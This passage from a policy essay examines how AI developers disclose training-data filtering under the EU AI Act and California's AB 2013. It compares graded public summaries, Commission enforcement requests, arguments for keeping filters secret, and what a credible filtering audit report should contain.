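The California Legislature (2024) passed a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have to state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, and for what purpose. This is a more direct question about filtering than any in the EU form, but a sentence such as "we removed low-quality and unsafe text to improve the model" might satisfy it. The lawyer Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*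 that the law requires developers to publish only "high-level" information, doesn't define that term, and provides no compliance mechanism. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an analysis for a state assembly committee predicted that the law would be enforced under California's unfair competition law.

Neither law requires developers to give an account of what they excluded, how much of it there was or whose text it was.

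### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed the first EU summaries of training content against 242 checks. It uses a transparency score for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score for whether people can find and understand it. In January 2026, the researchers found four summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one.

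| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The researchers count all but Phi-4 as passing. They had first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. That March, their paper *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers still had not published any.

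A high grade means the developer filled in the Commission's form well. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing, and the form doesn't cover most filtering, so a developer could get an A without describing a quality filter. Bria scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, partly because it trains only on licensed data, which the form requires little detail about. The grades also depend on some judgement, because one researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, rather than both scoring independently.

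The leading developers began to publish their summaries around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated four days earlier. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued to track the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had named the specific sites it crawled, although the form requires this.

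The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page currently lists 80 summaries, and 46 models that the lab believes are missing one. For transparency, OpenAI's and Google's summaries have a C+, Anthropic's a C or C+, and Meta's a C. For usefulness, Google's have a C and the other three companies' have a D+.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission has not named the companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on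 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and noted that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

In early August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's current list also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The requests may have prompted some of the new summaries, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but this power covers the summary the law requires. The Commission can't use the form to make developers disclose removals that the form leaves out.

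Model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model, have not supplied this missing information. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the accounts of training data in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 cards as very brief. O'Brien and colleagues had found the same lack of detail about hazard filters in 2025. Some commercial developers are exceptions, such as Reflection AI, whose technical report gives several of its filtering rules.

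The difference is clearest when the GPT-6 Astra summary is set beside the Olmo 3 report:

| Question | GPT-6 Astra summary | Olmo 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Which Common Crawl snapshots did the developers use? | Not stated | 104, from 2013 to 2024 |
| How much web text did they start with? | Not stated | 252.6 billion documents |
| How much did each step remove? | Not stated | A count for each step |
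| What did the quality classifier treat as good text? | Not stated | Mostly plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations |
| How much text was left? | More than 10 trillion tokens, from all sources | 3.15 billion web documents |

On illegal content, OpenAI says its measures "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so a reader can't tell which it used. It wrote "N/A" in the optional part on other processing. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the Apertus summary as an example to other developers, because it follows the form closely and marks the parts that don't apply. But the form doesn't require counts like those for Olmo 3, so even a summary as good as the Apertus one can't replace them.

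### The case for secrecy

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their filters secret. Reflection AI's estimate of the computation its classifier saves suggests how valuable a good filter can be. The European Commission accepted this reason for secrecy and designed the form to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small teams can publish a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This answers complaints about effort well, but it is less convincing about trade secrets, because a small open project may have no data advantage to protect.

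An audit doesn't need the developer's filtering recipe. A competitor would struggle to rebuild a classifier from a table of removal rates by topic and region. Page-by-page decisions reveal more, since someone with a million of them could train a fairly good imitation of the classifier. Developers can therefore reasonably limit the number of requests and provide only counts for groups of pages.

Another argument for secrecy is that disclosure enables misuse. A spammer who knows how a quality classifier works can write pages that score well, and someone who knows the terms on a hazard blocklist can avoid them. This is a good reason to withhold a hazard filter's exact terms and thresholds, but a weaker reason to withhold its purpose or error rates. O'Brien and colleagues published the purpose and error rates of their biology filter, along with a sample of its terms.

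Secrecy also hides mistakes from outsiders. Dodge and colleagues measured how C4's blocklist affected African American English, which was possible because they could rebuild the corpus without the blocklist. If the list had been secret, the developers would have had to find the problem themselves.

Developers may also worry about lawsuits. A log showing that a company removed a collection of pirated books also shows that the company had downloaded them. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that developers have become more secretive partly to avoid liability. Fear of liability might lead companies to resist an audit, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept less information.

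### What a credible audit report should contain

A reader can judge an audit by checking whether the report includes the following:

- The exact versions of the model and pipeline, who paid for the audit, what access the auditors had, and whether the developers could edit the findings.
- The stated purpose of each filter, and a definition of each excluded domain that is clear enough for someone else to apply.
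- The sources that the developers rejected or never collected, as well as the text that filters removed.
- Removal rates for each group, with sample sizes and confidence intervals, measured on pages drawn before filtering. If the auditors rebuilt a filter, the report should say which parts they had to guess.
- The number of removed and kept documents that people read, how often the reviewers agreed, and whose standard they used to decide that a removal was wrongful.
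- Scores for the excluded and control domains, with the number of questions, sample questions and a separate count of refusals.
- The evidence that the filter caused any gap. If there were no paired models, the report should call the filter a possible cause.
- Which groups and tests the auditors chose before seeing the results, and every result from those tests, including the ones that found no gap.
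- What the developers refused to provide, and which conclusions depend on it.
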